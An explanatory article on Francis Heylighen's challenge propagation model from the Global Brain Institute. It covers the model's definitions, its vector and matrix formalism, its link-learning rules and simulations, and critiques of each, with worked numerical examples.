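# The Global Brain Institute's challenge propagation model and its mathematics

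## What a challenge is and why it is passed on

Challenge propagation is a model of how people and machines can together solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. Each does the part it can and passes the rest on. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen developed the model from 2012 with colleagues at the Global Brain Institute (GBI) of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The institute opened that year with a private sponsor's grant and Heylighen as director. Michael Peters, who writes on the philosophy of education, lists the institute's aims in PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019): to develop a long-term theory of the information society, build a mathematical and simulation model of the global brain, survey the technologies that affect it, and study its effects on education, democracy and peace, among other things.

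*The Global Brain FAQ* defines the "global brain" as the intelligent network that all people on the planet form together with their computers and communication links. Under this definition, no person, organisation or computer controls the network. Peters doubts this because undersea cables carry about 99 percent of internet traffic and a few technology companies own a growing share of them. Peters expects whoever owns the cables to govern the internet.

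The institute calls the intelligence of such a network distributed intelligence. In *Towards a Global Brain*, a summer-school lecture in Montreal, Heylighen (2014) defined it as an ability to solve problems and process information that arises from the coordinated interactions of many people and computers rather than residing in any one of them. A listener asked whose needs it would serve, given that people want such different things. Heylighen replied that in the model every agent has its own needs, and the collective need is to satisfy as many of these as possible. The global brain therefore has no wishes of its own in the model, and its intelligence is measured by the total benefit that all the agents extract. This measure is utilitarian and has the usual difficulty that a large gain for some agents can hide a loss for others.

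### Webs that learn

By the mid-1990s several writers had compared the Internet to a brain. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that none of them explained how this brain would learn, think or solve problems. He and Johan Bollen set out to supply a mechanism.

*The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) proposed that the web could learn by Hebb's rule, an idea from the study of neural networks, so that things people often use together become more strongly connected. A link between two web pages would grow stronger when many users followed it and weaker when few did. The system would also try out new links. If a user went from page A to B to C, it would add a direct link from A to C and a return link from B to A, then keep only those that people used. *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen,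 1996) tested such rules on networks of English nouns, which several thousand people browsed over the Internet. The words started with random connections, and the visitors' choices gradually arranged them by meaning.

Heylighen and Bollen based their account of thinking on spreading activation, a model of how one idea calls up another in memory. Each concept that bears on a question gets a starting number. This number is multiplied by the strength of each of the concept's links and passed along that link, and numbers that reach the same concept are added together. The process repeats until an answer stands out or the numbers become too small to matter. Their example is an owner whose dog keeps licking the mirror. A keyword search finds nothing if nobody has written about dogs licking mirrors. But activation spreads from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching",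 and so picks out a text about animals that like to touch glass surfaces.

Nine years later Rodriguez, Heylighen and Steinbock (2005), in *Particle-Flow Networks for Individual and Collective Intelligence*, broke the activation into "particles", each carrying some "energy" from node to node. A particle takes a link with probability proportional to the link's strength, so a node with links of strength 5, 3 and 2 sends about half its particles down the strongest. To solve a problem, one releases particles at the nodes that describe it and checks which possible solution collects the most energy. The nodes could be concepts or people. Their three demonstrations were a word network that solved simple verbal IQ tests, a scheme for delegating votes in an electronic democracy, and a system to support peer review in online paper archives.

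Challenge propagation keeps the weighted links and the rule of probability. Unlike challenges, the particles have no content. A particle arriving at an expert carries only an amount of energy, and the expert does no work on it. The 1996 learning rule has a related weakness, because it strengthens the links people follow, even those that lead thousands of people to a useless page.

### Actions, agents and challenges

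The vocabulary that fills these gaps comes from *Challenges, Agents and Coordination*, a seminar Heylighen gave in Brussels in June 2011. He proposed describing the world as made of actions instead of particles of matter. An action is an elementary process that turns a state A into a state B, written A → B, such as a chemical reaction or something a person does. An agent is a stable catalyst of actions. A challenge is a condition that elicits an action from an agent.

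"Catalyst" has its chemical meaning here. Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, write the reaction as A + X → A + Y, where A now stands for the agent. The agent must be present for X to become Y, but it comes out unchanged and can then act on the next X. An agent is then defined by the list of actions it can perform, and the list shows what it "wants". Suppose an agent turns X into Y, Y into Z, and U into Z, and leaves Z alone. Wherever the agent starts, it ends at Z, and it returns to Z if something pushes it back to Y. Mathematicians call such an end state an attractor. Heylighen and Beigi call it the agent's goal, and their challenges include the disturbances that push the agent off course.

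Heylighen applied these terms to collective problem-solving in GBI Working Paper 2012-01, later published in *Collective Intelligence* (2014), an issue of the *Spanda Journal* edited by Momo. His term "challenge" covers both problems and opportunities. Theories of intelligence usually start from problems, but an agent that only solved problems would do nothing when nothing was wrong, and would miss food, partners and bargains. Heylighen defines a challenge as "a promise of fitness gain for action relative to inaction", where fitness is the capacity to survive, grow and reproduce. Heylighen and Beigi illustrate the two cases with a poisonous snake and a tasty treat. Someone who ignores the snake may end up worse off than before, while someone who ignores the treat only misses a gain. Both are challenges because the definition requires only that acting be better than not acting.

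There is also a practical reason to treat problems and opportunities as one concept, since separate theories would describe the same process twice. Heylighen's *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, a later article on offer networks (a proposed exchange system without money), gives the example of somebody looking for a date. The request goes to a friend, Carl, who asks Lisa, who asks Beth. Beth could just as well know nothing of the request and introduce a single friend to Lisa, who introduces him to Carl, who introduces him to the person looking. The problem travels outwards in the first case and the opportunity travels inwards in the second, but both pass through the same acquaintances and lead to the same result.

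The word "promise" matters because the agent acts before it knows the outcome. Heylighen assumes bounded rationality, meaning that no agent has the time or knowledge to work out the best possible response. Some responses are simple look-ups, like a reflex, and others are elaborate rules of thumb. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry without calculating its chances of survival. Bitterness is a sign of poison, and evolution has favoured animals that react to it.

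Bounded rationality also explains why agents pass challenges on. They would have no reason to if they could work everything out and do everything themselves. An architect, for example, can draw up the plan of a house but cannot build it. The plan is an improvement on having nothing, and it gives a contractor, a carpenter or a plumber something useful to do. Heylighen uses the term "relaxation" for this kind of improvement, which brings the situation closer to what somebody needs. Whatever remains is a challenge for the next agent, and the process stops when no further improvement is worth the investment.

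This led Heylighen to reverse the standard account of problem-solving, in which a single agent searches a space of possible problem states until it finds a solution. In the working paper, the challenge moves through a space of agents, and the theorist follows the challenge. The model can then include any number of agents, because nobody has to describe any agent's whole plan.

### A question passed among colleagues

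Heylighen and Beigi follow a client's request through an organisation. They use the letters U to Y in place of details, and the details given here are invented. A client phones to say that the firm's invoices arrive as blank pages (U). John takes the call and recognises a fault in the billing system (V), but he knows nothing more about billing, so he rings Ann. Ann knows that this kind of fault lies in the program that converts invoices for printing (W), and that Barbara looks after that program. Barbara sees at once that a software licence has expired (X), which is a matter for Tom's department. Tom recommends renewing the licence (Y), and Jane does so.

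John has added a classification, Ann a location, Barbara a diagnosis and Tom a remedy, and Jane has carried it out. The organisation as a whole "knows" that blank invoices call for a new licence, although none of the five knew it when the phone rang. The first four also chose whom to tell next. Suppose Barbara is working in another office and does not hear her phone. The client gets no answer, though all the necessary knowledge is still in the building. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that the connections are themselves part of what the organisation knows. This is their best argument for distributed intelligence, and it holds even if one rejects their larger claims about mind.

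Chains of acquaintances are slow, and they often miss the person best placed to help. The Internet can send a question to anyone immediately, and software can choose the recipient, so Heylighen expects the Internet to make society as a whole more intelligent. The network also has to learn which recipients are good ones. In the discussion of the Montreal lecture, a listener objected that the web spreads spam and falsehood as readily as useful knowledge, and asked whether this could be called "collective stupidity". Heylighen answered that in the model a link grows stronger only if the recipient benefits from what it carries. Nobody benefits from spam, so people come to trust its senders less.

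This improves on the 1996 rule and deals with spam. It deals less well with a flattering rumour or a false cure, which the receiver is glad to have because they enjoy it or believe it. Benefit in the model is relative to the receiver's own needs, so if those include reassurance, a link that delivers comforting falsehoods will also get stronger.

The office example also makes it look easier than it is to explain why agents pass challenges on. John, Ann and Barbara work for the same organisation, so the client's problem is to some degree a problem for all of them. Between strangers, the next agent might want the unsolved remainder if they could benefit from it, but it is less clear why the previous agent would bother to send it. Heylighen suggests that someone who introduces a lonely friend to other people feels better as well, which is plausible among friends but does not extend to strangers.

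### Memes and activation

*Modeling Memetic Diffusion* (Spitzberg, 2013) describes a meme, in Richard Dawkins's sense, as an act or structure of meaning that people can replicate by imitating it. Heylighen had worked on memes, and the working paper likewise shifts the viewpoint from the person to the thing that spreads. However, a meme succeeds when there are many copies of it, whether or not it benefits the people who carry them, while a challenge succeeds when somebody resolves it completely and nothing remains to spread.

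Models of memes also tend to treat the meme as fixed, whereas every agent that works on a challenge alters it. This contrast is weaker than it was in 2012. The Santa Fe Institute's *Going viral* describes a newer model, of "self-reinforcing cascades", in which a belief or a joke changes as it passes from person to person. In that model the changes help the belief or joke spread further, while less of a challenge normally remains after each useful step.

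Challenge propagation is closer to spreading activation, from which it takes the weighted network. It adds content to what travels through the network, skill to the nodes, a test of benefit to the learning rule, and values. Heylighen and Beigi present their approach as a generalisation of the work of Edwin Hutchins, who studied how groups think by tracing how the state of one agent affects the state of the next. Such a description covers the flow of information but leaves out whether the information helps or hinders the agent that receives it. An agent has little reason to act on information that does neither.

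### How much the concept leaves out

The definition of a challenge covers snakes, treats, blank invoices and lonely friends, but it still excludes a good deal for any one person. If it covered everything, calling something a challenge would tell us nothing about it. A weather report for a city the person will never visit is not a challenge. Oddly, neither is a disaster the person can do nothing about, because acting has to bring some advantage over not acting. An approaching asteroid is a terrible problem for a shepherd, but it is a challenge only for someone who has the means to deflect it.

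In the model, telling an astronomer has to count as acting, because ringing Ann was most of what John did. But if forwarding is an action, anything that might be useful to somebody can be a challenge for everybody who hears of it, and the boundary of what counts as a challenge becomes very loose.

The definition of a challenge is even looser about what counts as an agent. Heylighen and Beigi see no formal criterion for deciding which systems have goals, so they attribute goals to all of them. In their terms, a ball "desires" to be at the bottom of the hill, and an unstable atom "decides" when to decay. They defend this as a useful way to make predictions, and for the ball it may be. But if a slope counts as a challenge to a ball, comparing acting with not acting is pointless, because the ball cannot refrain from rolling. Heylighen and Beigi themselves observe that a simple agent has to react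 to the conditions it senses, while a living one may notice a condition and ignore it, and they could have used this difference to decide which systems have goals.

Heylighen has since drawn the line in much the same place. In the 2026 paper, only living systems have goals, and atoms, billiard balls and rivers "do not care about what happens to them". This position is more useful and keeps the concept from being trivial, but it makes machines hard to place. The model counts devices as agents, and agents must have needs. In the Montreal discussion, Heylighen had already said that a laptop has no autonomous goals and extends its user's mind as a telescope extends eyesight. The needs of a device in the network would then have to come from its user.

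The reasoning can also be circular. If an observer infers what people need from what they do, every action counts as a response to a challenge, and no observation could show otherwise. Memes have a similar problem. Horta Ribeiro (2019) asks what exactly spreads when "Thou shall not kill" spreads: the words, the idea, the religion, or the notion of religion in general. One can always pick the level that suits the theory. Likewise, one cannot tell from the facts whether the blank invoices and the expired licence are one challenge that travelled or several in a row. An observer can avoid circular reasoning by stating each agent's needs before watching what it does. The institute's mathematical paper does this by giving every agent a list of numbers for what it needs and defining the challenge as the difference between that list and the situation the agent meets.

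## How the mathematical model works

Heylighen described the model with Evo Busseniers, Viktoras Veitas, Clément Vidal and David Weinbaum in GBI Working Paper 2012-05, which the group revised until 2014. The model runs in cycles. An agent receives a challenge from another agent or from a generator that feeds new challenges into the network. The agent processes the challenge and may send what remains of it along a link, and the result changes the strength of that link. The formulas below are a reconstruction from summaries of the model by Heylighen and his co-authors, and the farm example used to explain them is invented.

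### From situation to challenge

Two people, A and B, run a small farm. They have one load of firewood and eight crates of apples, which gives the situation vector (1, 8). Both would like five of each, so their need vectors are (5, 5). Heylighen, in *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, a talk of May 2013 that shares its title with the working paper, subtracted the need from the situation to get the challenge:

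challenge = situation − need = (1, 8) − (5, 5) = (−4, 3)

The negative number represents a problem, a shortage of four loads of firewood, and the positive number represents an opportunity, three crates of apples that somebody could sell or press into cider. Adding the two numbers without their signs gives the challenge a size of 7. A realistic vector would be sparse, meaning that almost all of its many entries would be zero, because any one situation touches only a few of an agent's needs.

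Defining a challenge by subtraction slightly changes what counts as one. Under Heylighen's verbal definition, an approaching asteroid is not a challenge to a shepherd who can do nothing about it. In the vector model it is an enormous challenge, because the gap between situation and need exists whether or not the shepherd can close it. The shepherd gains nothing from the challenge but can still pass it to an astronomer. This is an improvement because it separates the size of a problem from the ability to solve it, and it removes the need to decide whether forwarding a challenge counts as acting on it.

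The signs are less satisfactory, because a surplus of some quantities, such as noise, is a nuisance rather than an opportunity. Whoever sets up the vectors therefore has to choose quantities of which more is better, such as quiet. Outside a farm, it is often hard to say what the quantities would be. In the discussion of *Towards a Global Brain*, a commenter thought that formalising challenges would take "an elaborate semantic platform", meaning software that can work out what a request is about. Another proposed Wikipedia as a test case. Heylighen agreed that Wikipedia was a nearly ideal example of a global brain at work, but said that the institute had found no elegant way to interpret its public data so as to confirm or refute the model.

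### Processing and passing on

A's skills form a processing matrix, a square table of numbers that multiplies the challenge. A is good at cutting wood and can halve a shortage of it, but does nothing about apples. A's matrix therefore has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and each row produces one entry of the new challenge:

0.5 × (−4) + 0 × 3 = −2

0 × (−4) + 1 × 3 = 3

The challenge shrinks from (−4, 3) to (−2, 3). Its size falls from 7 to 5, so A's benefit is 2.

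The farm now has three loads of firewood and eight crates of apples. A tells B about this situation, (3, 8), and B subtracts the need, (5, 5), which again gives (−2, 3). B makes cider, so B's matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.2), cuts the surplus of apples to a fifth. This leaves (−2, 0.6), for a benefit of 2.4. Together they have extracted 4.4, while A alone would have extracted 2 and B alone 2.4. That leaves 2.6 for somebody with other skills.

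A has to pass on the situation rather than a list of A's own gaps, because the next agent may want something else. Suppose B is content with three loads of firewood and likes having eight crates of apples. B's need, (3, 8), then equals the situation, so B has no challenge and gains nothing. In the 2013 talk, Heylighen said that the benefits one agent fails to extract remain available to the next. This is true only as far as the two agents share needs. He assumed that they mostly do, saying in the Montreal discussion that the agents' needs "tend to be variations around the most common default". That assumption is reasonable for food and shelter, but much less so for political demands.

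The model could also let agents' needs change. *Hierarchical organization versus self-organization* (2014) describes a related model, inspired by ecosystems, in which one agent's waste can be a neighbour's food. Agents do better by adapting their need vectors to their neighbours' waste. An agent that uses more of this waste gets more food and so produces more waste, which benefits others in turn. Fitness ended up significantly higher than in a version where better-fed agents produced no extra waste. This kind of adaptation makes sense for bacteria but is harder to judge in people, because someone who has learned to want whatever is available will look well served.

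### What a matrix cannot express

Both matrices so far act on each entry separately, so the order of work makes no difference. B could make the cider first, and each would gain the same as before. The gains stay the same because size is measured by adding absolute values. If size were measured by geometric length, which is 5 for (−4, 3), A would gain 1.39 by cutting the wood before B makes the cider and 1.96 by cutting it afterwards.

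Other matrices let an agent use one thing to obtain another. A trader whose matrix has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) exchanges half the spare apples for firewood, one crate for one load. This turns (−4, 3) into (−2.5, 1.5), a benefit of 3. The order in which the agents act now affects the result. The remaining challenge has a size of 2 if A cuts wood before the trader comes, and 2.75 if the trader comes first. A matrix can therefore represent some of the ways one agent's work affects the next agent's.

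A matrix cannot represent all of this, because matrix multiplication is linear. If the challenge doubles, so does the response, so A halves a shortage of four thousand loads as well as it halves a shortage of four. If the challenge changes sign, the response does too, so A must also be able to halve a surplus of firewood, even though cutting more wood would increase the surplus.

A more serious limitation of a linear model is that its response to two things together is always the sum of its responses to each alone. Many actions depend on a combination. Heylighen's article on offer networks gives the rule "tiger + jungle → flee". A sensible person runs from a tiger in the jungle, but not from a tiger in a zoo or a jungle without tigers. In a linear model, if neither the tiger nor the jungle produces a response alone, the two together produce none either.

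A modeller could solve this by adding a separate entry for each combination, such as "tiger in the jungle", but 20 conditions have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. Writing the joint condition into the rule is easier. Heylighen and Beigi do this with their chemical notation, in which several conditions on the left of an arrow together produce those on the right.

### How links learn

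Once A has cut the wood, the weights of A's links set the probabilities that A sends the challenge to B or to somebody else. A weight of 0.5 could mean that A uses that link half the time. Or only the proportions could matter, as in the particle networks of 2005, so that two links of equal weight carry equal traffic whatever that weight is. In *Simulating the Global Brain with MATLAB*, a talk on a software version of the model, Busseniers (2013) listed the percentage of challenges that agents send as a separate parameter, alongside the learning rate of the links.

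According to the working paper's abstract, a link grows with the benefit to both sender and receiver, but Heylighen said in the Montreal discussion that it grows only if the receiver benefits. These two rules can lead to different networks. Suppose the link from A to B has a weight of 0.5, A's benefit is 2, B's benefit is 2.4, and the learning rate, the amount that one unit of benefit adds to the weight, is 0.05. Adding both benefits gives a new weight of 0.5 + 0.05 × (2 + 2.4) = 0.72, while counting only B's benefit gives 0.5 + 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.62. A third possibility is to multiply the two benefits.

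| Rule for the link from A to B | New weight if B gains 2.4 | New weight if B gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Add both benefits | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Count only the receiver's benefit | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Multiply the benefits | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Under the additive rule, the link grows even when B gains nothing, because A's benefit from before B received the challenge also counts. The network is therefore slow to favor good recipients over bad ones. Suppose A has a second link of weight 0.5, to C, who never benefits, and sends ten such challenges to each of them. The weights rise to 2.7 for B and 1.5 for C, and if only relative weights matter, C still receives 36 percent of what A sends next. If only the receiver's benefit counts, the weights are 1.7 and 0.5, and C's share falls to 23 percent.

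Multiplying the two benefits would reconcile Heylighen's two statements, since both would count and the link would still grow only if the receiver gains. This rule resembles Hebb's, but under it an agent with no use for a challenge could never learn where to send it. Busseniers's talk described interchangeable "styles" of updating the network, so the model can accommodate more than one rule.

None of these rules rewards an agent for passing a challenge to the right person. In the office with the blank invoices, Ann might understand nothing about the fault except that Barbara should hear of it. She would then relax none of the challenge and gain no benefit, so John's link to her would get no stronger from her side, even though he was right to tell her. To learn from such cases, the network would have to pass some of Barbara's benefit back along the chain. Machine learning researchers know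 this as the credit assignment problem.

The three rules also only strengthen links, whereas in Heylighen's 2013 talk the network weakens counterproductive links and eventually eliminates them. A simple fix is to reduce a link's weight by a tenth each time an agent uses it. If only the receiver's benefit counts, the weight of the link from A to B then rises from 0.5 to 0.57 when B gains 2.4 and falls to 0.45 when B gains nothing.

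Heylighen's reply to the "collective stupidity" objection is that people come to trust spammers less, which depends on some weakening of this kind in the links. But if only the proportions between weights matter, a spammer whose links all fade from 0.5 to 0.05 sends as much as before, so the weights must also limit total traffic. Even then, the same number represents the receiver's trust and controls the sender's behaviour. Real spammers don't stop because their recipients distrust them, which is why email programs filter messages at the receiving end.

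The learning rule still cannot eliminate a false cure that the patient believes in, because the situation vector describes only what the agent experiences. The definition of a challenge has no second vector for the actual situation. In a simulation, the modeller could add one and make the links depend on it, but nobody could do this for every claim on the Internet.

### Copying, attention and payment

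The working paper calls a component of a challenge rival if using it depletes it, as B's cider uses up the apples. Non-rival components, such as information, keep their value when somebody uses them. Suppose a component starts at 3, and B and then C each cut what they receive to a fifth. If the component is rival, B gains 2.4 and leaves 0.6, from which C gains 0.48, and the total gain cannot exceed 3 however many agents follow. If it is non-rival, C also receives the full 3 and gains 2.4, so a thousand agents could gain 2,400 in total.

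A commenter in the Montreal discussion objected that information needs storage and bandwidth, and is therefore scarce too. Heylighen conceded that physical limits exist but thought them so remote, compared with the limits on gold or caviar, that people can share most information without considering them. He is right about storage, but a reader's time is much scarcer, and the model accounts for this by giving each agent a queue of limited capacity. Selection criteria determine which waiting challenge the agent takes up, such as the largest or the one from the sender it trusts most. The queue also makes spam harmful. A useless message has a benefit of zero, so it does no harm by itself, but in a full queue it takes the place of something useful.

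Agents in the paper have several other properties. A preference vector sets how much each component matters to the agent, which is useful because the size of 7 came from adding firewood to apples. If firewood matters twice as much to A, A's benefit from cutting wood could count as 4. An agent's "IQ" is most naturally read as a general ability that strengthens or weakens all its skills. With its skills at half strength, A might remove a quarter of the shortage and gain 1. "Mood" would be a temporary state that can change how an agent responds to the same challenge. Even the agent with the highest IQ in the network would do well to pass challenges on when its queue is full.

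The Global Brain Institute also planned to add markets and reputation, which could give agents a reason to forward challenges to strangers. In a market, B could pay A for the challenge. At a price of 1, A would end up with 3 and B with 1.4, and both would be better off than if A had kept the challenge to itself. A link weight records only the dealings between two agents, while a reputation would let C benefit from B's experience with A before first dealing with A. Dishonest agents would also have a reason to fake their reputations.

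### Adding up the benefits

In the mathematical model, a challenge is always a challenge for an individual agent, since only agents have need vectors, and distributed intelligence is the sum of the agents' benefits. One reader of Heylighen's concept paper found this point unclear, in a comment posted on an Athabasca University site as *challenge propagation towards a theory of distributed intelligence and the global brain*. The reader argued that a challenge must be a challenge for somebody, but could not tell who that would be, and found it hard to see what fitness could mean for a collective apart from its usefulness to the members.

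In the Montreal discussion, Heylighen summed up the aim as "the greatest happiness for the greatest number". Adding up the agents' gains measures total happiness but not how many agents share it. The total is 4.4 whether A gains 2 and B gains 2.4 or A gains all 4.4 and B gains nothing. Preference vectors can make this worse, because an agent whose preferences are ten times as high as everyone else's counts as much as ten agents unless the modeller puts all the vectors on the same scale.

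The total can leave out harm to bystanders. Suppose that C also lives on the farm and needs (3, 8). Once A has cut the wood, C has everything C wants. B then makes cider, which leaves 5.6 crates of apples, 2.4 fewer than C needs. C has lost as much as B has gained, but the total is still 4.4, because an agent's benefit comes from the challenges it processes and C has processed none. For the same reason, the total leaves out some good effects, such as B's cider relieving A of a surplus.

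Heylighen recognises such conflicts in the article on offer networks. For example, some people want to turn a patch of forest into farmland, and others want to protect the species that live there. He thinks part of the function of intelligence is to find a trade-off or, better still, a solution that satisfies both sides. But a network that learns only from the benefits of senders and receivers gets no feedback that favours such a solution if the people who care about the forest never receive the challenge.

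Summed benefit also measures relief rather than well-being. An agent who already has everything adds nothing to the total, while owners who rebuild their farm after it burns down every year add a great deal. A network with more problems can therefore score higher. To compare two networks fairly, one would have to give both the same challenges or divide the benefit by the size of the incoming challenges. A and B, for example, relaxed 4.4 out of 7, or 63 percent. With non-rival components this figure could exceed 100 percent, unless one counted the challenge again for every agent that received it.

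## What the simulations did and what they showed

The Global Brain Institute used simulations because a network in which every exchange alters the links for the next one is hard to work through by hand, unlike the example of two people and a load of firewood. Heylighen wanted to explore how agents form "synergetic assemblies", groups that extract more benefit together than their members could separately. He left the first results to Busseniers, who presented them on 24 May 2013, a week after his talk.

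### The Matlab prototype

Busseniers wrote the prototype in Matlab, a programming environment for matrix calculations. The prototype had interchangeable styles of processing and sending challenges, in addition to its styles of updating the network, and it had many parameters. Busseniers mainly looked at how much the distributed intelligence increased. The first runs varied a single parameter to test the group's hypotheses, and later runs explored the possible settings more widely. Busseniers also examined the topology, or pattern of links, of the evolved network and tried to find out which kinds of agents connect to each other.

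Varying one parameter at a time is a reasonable start, but it can mislead. If agents send no challenges, the learning rate makes no difference, and someone who tested it only under that setting would conclude that learning is useless. Testing combinations of settings solves this problem, but there are many to test. Three styles each of processing, sending and updating, with five values for each of four parameters, give 16,875 versions of the model, and each needs several runs because agents choose recipients partly by chance. Anyone who tries enough versions will also find some that confirm the hypotheses.

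According to the working paper's abstract, distributed intelligence increased under the model's assumptions. Neither that abstract nor the one for Busseniers's talk gives the size of the network, the length of the runs or the size of the increase. They also don't describe the evolved network, which would have been a more surprising result than the increase.

Busseniers reported a different set of simulations much more fully in *Hierarchical organization versus self-organization*. These compared three fixed networks of 121 agents: a hierarchical one, a non-hierarchical one in which a few agents have many links, and a random one. In one simulation, each agent had a shade of grey and at every step moved halfway towards the average shade of its neighbours. Fitness was one divided by the typical difference between an agent and its neighbours. It averaged 132 in the hierarchical network, 124 in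 the non-hierarchical one and 92 in the random one. But the ranking was reversed when Busseniers measured how closely agents matched the network as a whole. The average difference was 0.008 in the random network and 0.035 in the hierarchical one, because each cluster in the hierarchy had settled on its own shade.

The best network therefore depended on the measure. The same could be true of challenge propagation, where the network with the highest total benefit might distribute it unevenly among the agents.

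### ChallProp and the plan for millions of agents

The working paper also described plans for a much larger version, with up to millions of agents, using distributed graph databases, which spread the data across several computers. A full table of link weights has an entry for every pair of agents. A thousand agents need a million entries, which any laptop can hold, but a million agents need a trillion, or about eight terabytes. A graph database stores only the links that exist, and a program can step from an agent to its neighbours without searching the rest. A million agents with a hundred links each need only a hundred million entries.

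*ChallProp* (Veitas, 2013), presented on 15 November 2013, describes the institute's own software framework for running such simulations and analysing the results. The mathematical model specifies what individual agents do, and Veitas wanted to study how the whole network behaves as a result. He described the network as a "dissipative" system, one that keeps its organisation only while something flows through it, as a whirlpool does. Here information flows through the network, and Veitas proposed to interpret the patterns in that flow as collective intelligence. This differs somewhat from Busseniers's criterion, because a network can become very efficient at moving information that benefits nobody. The patterns would still have to be checked against the agents' gains.

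ChallProp was modular, so the group could change the mathematical model without rewriting everything. Veitas hoped it would grow into a general tool for simulating collective intelligence. The institute put the code on Bitbucket as an open-source project. This was an advantage over a prototype known only from a talk, because outsiders could in principle inspect the rules and rerun the experiments.

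The larger plan seems to have stalled. Heylighen told the Montreal summer school in 2014 that his group was developing a large-scale simulation environment, and he used almost the same words in *The Global Brain*, a 2015 abstract for a talk in Vienna. The institute appears never to have published results from a run with millions of agents. By the time of his doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019), Veitas was experimenting with another framework, OfferNets, which simulates exchange without money.

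The thesis describes several difficulties with simulation on this scale. When many processes alter the same network at once, a search through it can return different results at different times, so a single run proves little. Agents with very large numbers of links can clog the system. Veitas also expects that recording and analysing the events will often take at least as much computing capacity as the simulation itself. Even if the institute had overcome these difficulties, a million invented agents would not necessarily resemble Internet users any more closely than a hundred do. A larger simulation would have helped with questions about scale, such as whether challenges still reach the right agent when there are a million wrong ones.

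### Why the total was likely to rise

The learning rule almost guarantees that distributed intelligence will increase, so the increase is less impressive than it sounds. In the earlier example, A sends ten challenges each to B, who gains 2.4 every time, and to C, who gains nothing. If only the receiver's benefit strengthens a link, B's share of what A sends next rises from 50 to 77 percent, which raises the average gain per challenge by 55 percent, from 1.2 to 1.85.

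This holds for any number of recipients. If the gains are fixed, only the proportions between weights matter and the learning rate is small, then each challenge A sends raises the expected average gain by approximately

learning rate × variance of the gains ÷ total weight

The variance is the average squared distance of the gains from their mean, counting each recipient in proportion to A's use of the link. At the start, both gains are 1.2 away from the mean, so the variance is 1.44. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a total weight of 1, the formula gives a rise in expected gain of 0.072, and an exact calculation gives 0.064. A variance cannot be negative, so the expected gain never falls, and it stays level only if all recipients benefit equally. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is a similar result in biology, which relates the rate at which fitness increases to how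 much it varies.

A listener in Montreal reached much the same conclusion without the algebra, commenting under *Towards a Global Brain* that the simulation seemed to support the "relatively unproblematic assumption" that coordination yields more benefit. The listener was right about the increase itself, which mainly confirms that the program did what its designers intended.

The full model is less predictable, however, because the gains are not fixed. If everyone learns to send challenges to B, B's queue fills up and B can no longer deal with them all. C may also be like Ann in the office, who gains nothing but knows whom to tell. Total benefit may then fall as learning strengthens the links to B over those to C. A simulation could show how often such things happen and under which settings, which nobody can work out from the learning rule alone.

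### More informative comparisons

The simplest control is to run the same challenges through the same agents with the links frozen at their starting weights. In the example this gives 1.2, so learning accounts for 0.65 of the 1.85. This control matters even more in a larger simulation, because benefit can rise for reasons unrelated to learning. For example, few challenges have had time to travel at the start of a run, so the total benefit per step rises as the network fills.

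A learned network might also do well just because a few busy agents keep challenges moving, regardless of whom they are linked to. One can check this by randomly rewiring the network after it has learned, so that every agent keeps the same number of links with the same weights but to different recipients. If benefit hardly drops, the agents have not learned whom to send challenges to.

Comparing the network with a central dispatcher would show how much it could still improve. A dispatcher that knew everybody's needs and skills would send every challenge to B, for an average gain of 2.4, and the learned links achieve 77 percent of that. Without such a comparison, a network that has stopped improving may seem to have found the best arrangement even when it hasn't. In *Hierarchical self-organization of non-cooperating individuals* (2013), for example, the ties among 32 agents froze in the first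 third of a run. The experimenters then added a large amount of random noise and removed it, and the network settled into a more stable arrangement with a higher overall score.

The dispatcher should also be tested with imperfect knowledge, because that is closer to how people find things online. Veitas observes in his thesis that most people reach the web through search engines, which keep a central index. If an imperfect dispatcher did as well as the learned links, there would be little reason to expect chains of agents to route challenges better than a search engine.

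Changing needs are a harder test because learning can then reduce the gain. Suppose that after those first twenty challenges B loses interest and C begins to gain 2.4. A still sends 77 percent to B, so the average gain falls to 0.55, less than half of what it would be if the links had never learned. On average, A must send another 29 challenges before the two links are equal again. Recovery takes longer after more experience, about 450 challenges if A had sent a hundred to each of B and C before the change. Links that weaken when they bring no benefit would recover sooner, and a simulation could compare how quickly they weaken with how quickly real needs change.

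Adding deceptive agents to the simulation would test Heylighen's answer to the "collective stupidity" objection. These agents could send challenges that, like the false cure, only appear to satisfy a need. If receivers' perceived benefit rises while their actual benefit falls, they have learned to trust the agents that deceive them.

Heylighen also claimed in the Montreal discussion that self-organising networks are intrinsically robust, because other parts take over the function of the damaged ones. Busseniers's 121-agent networks suggest that this depends on the kind of damage. When Busseniers removed agents at random from the hierarchical network, the greatest distance between any two agents did not change until the network fell apart at the 68th removal. Removing the best-connected agents first broke it apart at the sixth. These networks could not grow new links, so a learning network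 might do better. But learning could also make a network easier to destroy if it concentrates links on a few very useful agents, which is another reason the topology of the prototype's evolved network matters.

### A test on real messages

All these comparisons used artificial agents. To test whether the model describes the Internet, the working paper proposed converting messages from Twitter, email or Facebook into vectors by latent semantic analysis and checking whether the model could predict their spread better than chance.

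Latent semantic analysis represents texts according to which words tend to occur together. It starts from a table that counts how often each word occurs in each message. A matrix technique called singular value decomposition then finds the combinations of words that account for most of the table, and the analyst drops the weaker ones. Suppose there are five messages: "doctor", "physician", "doctor physician", "football" and "football" again. The strongest combination joins "doctor" and "physician", because they occur together in the third message. The next is "football", and the weakest is the difference between "doctor" and "physician". If the analyst keeps the first two, the messages "doctor" and "physician" both become (0.71, 0), although they have no word in common, while "football" becomes (0, 1). Real applications typically keep a few hundred combinations.

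A message's vector could serve as the situation vector. The researchers could estimate each user's need vector from the messages the user had written or passed on, estimate the link weights from past contacts, and use these to predict who will pass on a new message. This is a reasonable way to turn text into numbers, and it partly answers the complaint that formalising challenges would take an elaborate semantic platform.

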